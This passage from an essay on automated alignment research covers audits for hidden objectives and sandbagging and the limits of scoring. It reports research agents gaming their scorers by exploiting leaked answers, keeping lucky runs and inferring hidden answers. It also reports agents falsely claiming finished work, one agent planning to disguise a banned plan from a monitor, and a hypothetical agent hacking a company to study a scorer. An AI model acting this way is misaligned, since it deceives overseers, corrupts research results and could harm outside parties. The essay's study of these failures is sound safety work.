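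The study shows that an agent can lower a small model's deception score while planning against nature. The small model did not adapt to the agent's plans, and each attempt started from the same untrained copy. Other researchers had already done the difficult work of imagining how a model might deceive when they built the tests. But the agents ran on a general-purpose model that had learned a great deal about people, so the results don't show that a system without that knowledge would have done as well.

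### Looking for a hidden aim

A score helps much less when nobody knows what a model is hiding. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of giving answers that reward models would rate highly, even where the ratings were mistaken. Reward models are the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model.

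Three of the four teams found it. They searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team had no access to the training data or the model's internals.

These teams had to form hypotheses about the model's aim, with no score to show whether they were getting closer. Yet good access seems to have reduced their need to outwit the model. A team that finds the aim in the training data doesn't have to trick the model into revealing it. The model also couldn't respond to the investigation by rewriting that data. An AI that anticipated its auditors would be harder to investigate, just as a test yields little information once its subject can recognise it.

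Automated auditors have had partial success. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent was helped most by a tool that took the models out of their usual chat format, so some of the agent's success again came from access to the model rather than clever questioning.

An auditor can also avoid modelling the deceiver by training it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), summarised on the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Satvik Golechha*, concerns models that deliberately perform below their ability. One team of researchers prepared the models, and another tried to identify those that were holding back. Conversations with the models and simple examinations of their internals did not reliably distinguish the ones holding back from those that were just weak. Extra training on the task restored the full performance of the models that were holding back, whatever their reasons.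 But it also improved some honest models, so an auditor could wrongly accuse them of holding back.

The auditing experiments therefore partly support both sides. Tools can replace some of the reasoning about another mind, which is evidence for the separability view. But people chose the tools and interpreted the results, and they could draw on their own understanding of why someone might hide a goal.

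### Research with no clear measure of success

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the most important alignment research has no reliable score. They call a task crisp if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people make systematic errors when judging them.

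Deciding what a test result means is hard to supervise. A company can't release a powerful AI into dangerous situations to see whether it causes harm, so researchers have to use safer tests and judge how well those tests predict its behaviour. Choosing which research directions deserve more effort, a central part of research planning, is also hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues avoided both difficulties by fixing the problems and tests in advance.

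Combining evidence is also hard, because tests can fail together just as safeguards can. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be scheming or honest, and each of three tests catches 90% of schemers and never accuses an honest model. If the tests fail independently, a schemer passes all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and an AI that passes them has only a 0.1% chance of being a schemer. If all three tests miss the same schemers, a schemer passes them with probability 0.1, and an AI that passes has a 0.1/1.1 ≈ 9% chance of being a schemer. In that case, researchers who assumed independence would underestimate the chance by a factor of about 90. To know how often the tests miss the same schemers, researchers need to know why a schemer passes, which may require a model of how it thinks.

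Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could mislead people even if no agent means to deceive them. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones the reviewers don't notice. This is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about designs that appeal to reviewers but work badly. Training can therefore leave a supervisor with a false belief even if the agent does no strategic reasoning.

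Weak modelling of other minds could spoil an experiment. In one example, a research agent saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the AI under test could see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. The agent could write good code and statistics and still fail to consider what the AI under test would learn from the file name. A rule against revealing file names would fix this case, but the AI may pick up other clues that nobody has thought to hide.

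Agents also sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People could catch many of these errors fairly easily, but that may change as tasks become harder to check.

### Agents that studied their scorer

An earlier Anthropic study shows how agents can turn their research skills on the scoring system itself. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

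PGR = (trained model − weak model) / (best possible training − weak model)

"Best possible training" means training the strong model on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model reaches 80% with correct answers, and a new method gets it to 75%, then the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

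The comparison overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so partly fitted their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another did well only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

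The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They discovered patterns in the data that revealed correct answers, kept the luckiest of many training runs, and used the scorer's feedback to work out answers they were not supposed to see. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. No practical limit on the number of submissions helped, because the agents used their attempts more carefully.

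The researchers knew exactly what the agents were trying to maximise, but none of them had predicted these exploits. To predict them, the researchers would have had to search their own scorer for weaknesses as thoroughly as the agents did.

Chen and colleagues had stronger safeguards in the later study and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some attempts fell into more than one category:

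| Kind of cheating | Attempts | Ever among the top three methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same method again and hoping for a lucky score | 26 | Yes, once |
| Imitating the format of a test while trying to evade the monitor | 10 | No |
| Disguising a banned plan from the reviewer | 8 | No |

A separate AI monitor found these cases by reading the agents' records afterwards, so it may have missed others. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

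### Whether a scorer is an opponent

A scorer with fixed rules responds the same way to the same submission whatever the agent's goal, so learning to exploit it takes planning but not strategic reasoning. An agent that reruns a method to get a lucky score needs only statistics. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 3 points above the method's average.

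On this account, a research assistant with no opponent model would still exploit its scorer if it was rewarded for high scores. It might do so more as it became a better researcher, because it was built to find which changes raise a score. Removing strategic reasoning would not prevent this, so its developers would have to keep answers out of its reach, test its methods on data it had never used, and limit what it could learn from each submission. Exploiting a scorer would be poor evidence that the assistant could outwit its supervisors.

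The people who run the scorer do respond to the agent, however. When Wen and colleagues closed loopholes, they acted as its opponents. But an agent can treat each change as a new puzzle and solve it after the fact, as Ofria's simulated organisms did when he changed his test. It reasons strategically only if it predicts how people will react and plans for it. For example, an agent that expected its supervisors to close any loophole they noticed might keep its scores low enough to avoid attention.

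Some of the cheating in Chen and colleagues' study involved predicting how a monitor would react. One agent planned to include a banned kind of training example and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording. Choosing a description for the belief it would produce in the monitor is a simple case of strategic reasoning. An agent with no model of the monitor would have had trouble finding this tactic, though it might still have found it by trial and error if it could learn the monitor's habits from many rejected proposals.

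If exploiting scorers usually takes this form, removing an agent's opponent model would make its research more trustworthy. But in that case, today's research agents already use strategic reasoning in their ordinary work, and hiding a test offers less protection, because an agent that understands its supervisors can guess what they are likely to check.

Some cases would be harder to classify. Suppose an agent taking a test of hacking ability broke into another company's computers to find out how the test's scorer worked. It could investigate the scorer much as a researcher investigates an enzyme, and the computers' defences may stay the same whatever the agent does. The agent would need strategic reasoning only if it had to predict what the company's staff would notice. It could therefore harm people outside the laboratory using the same kind of planning it would use to study nature, with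 no interest in deceiving anyone.
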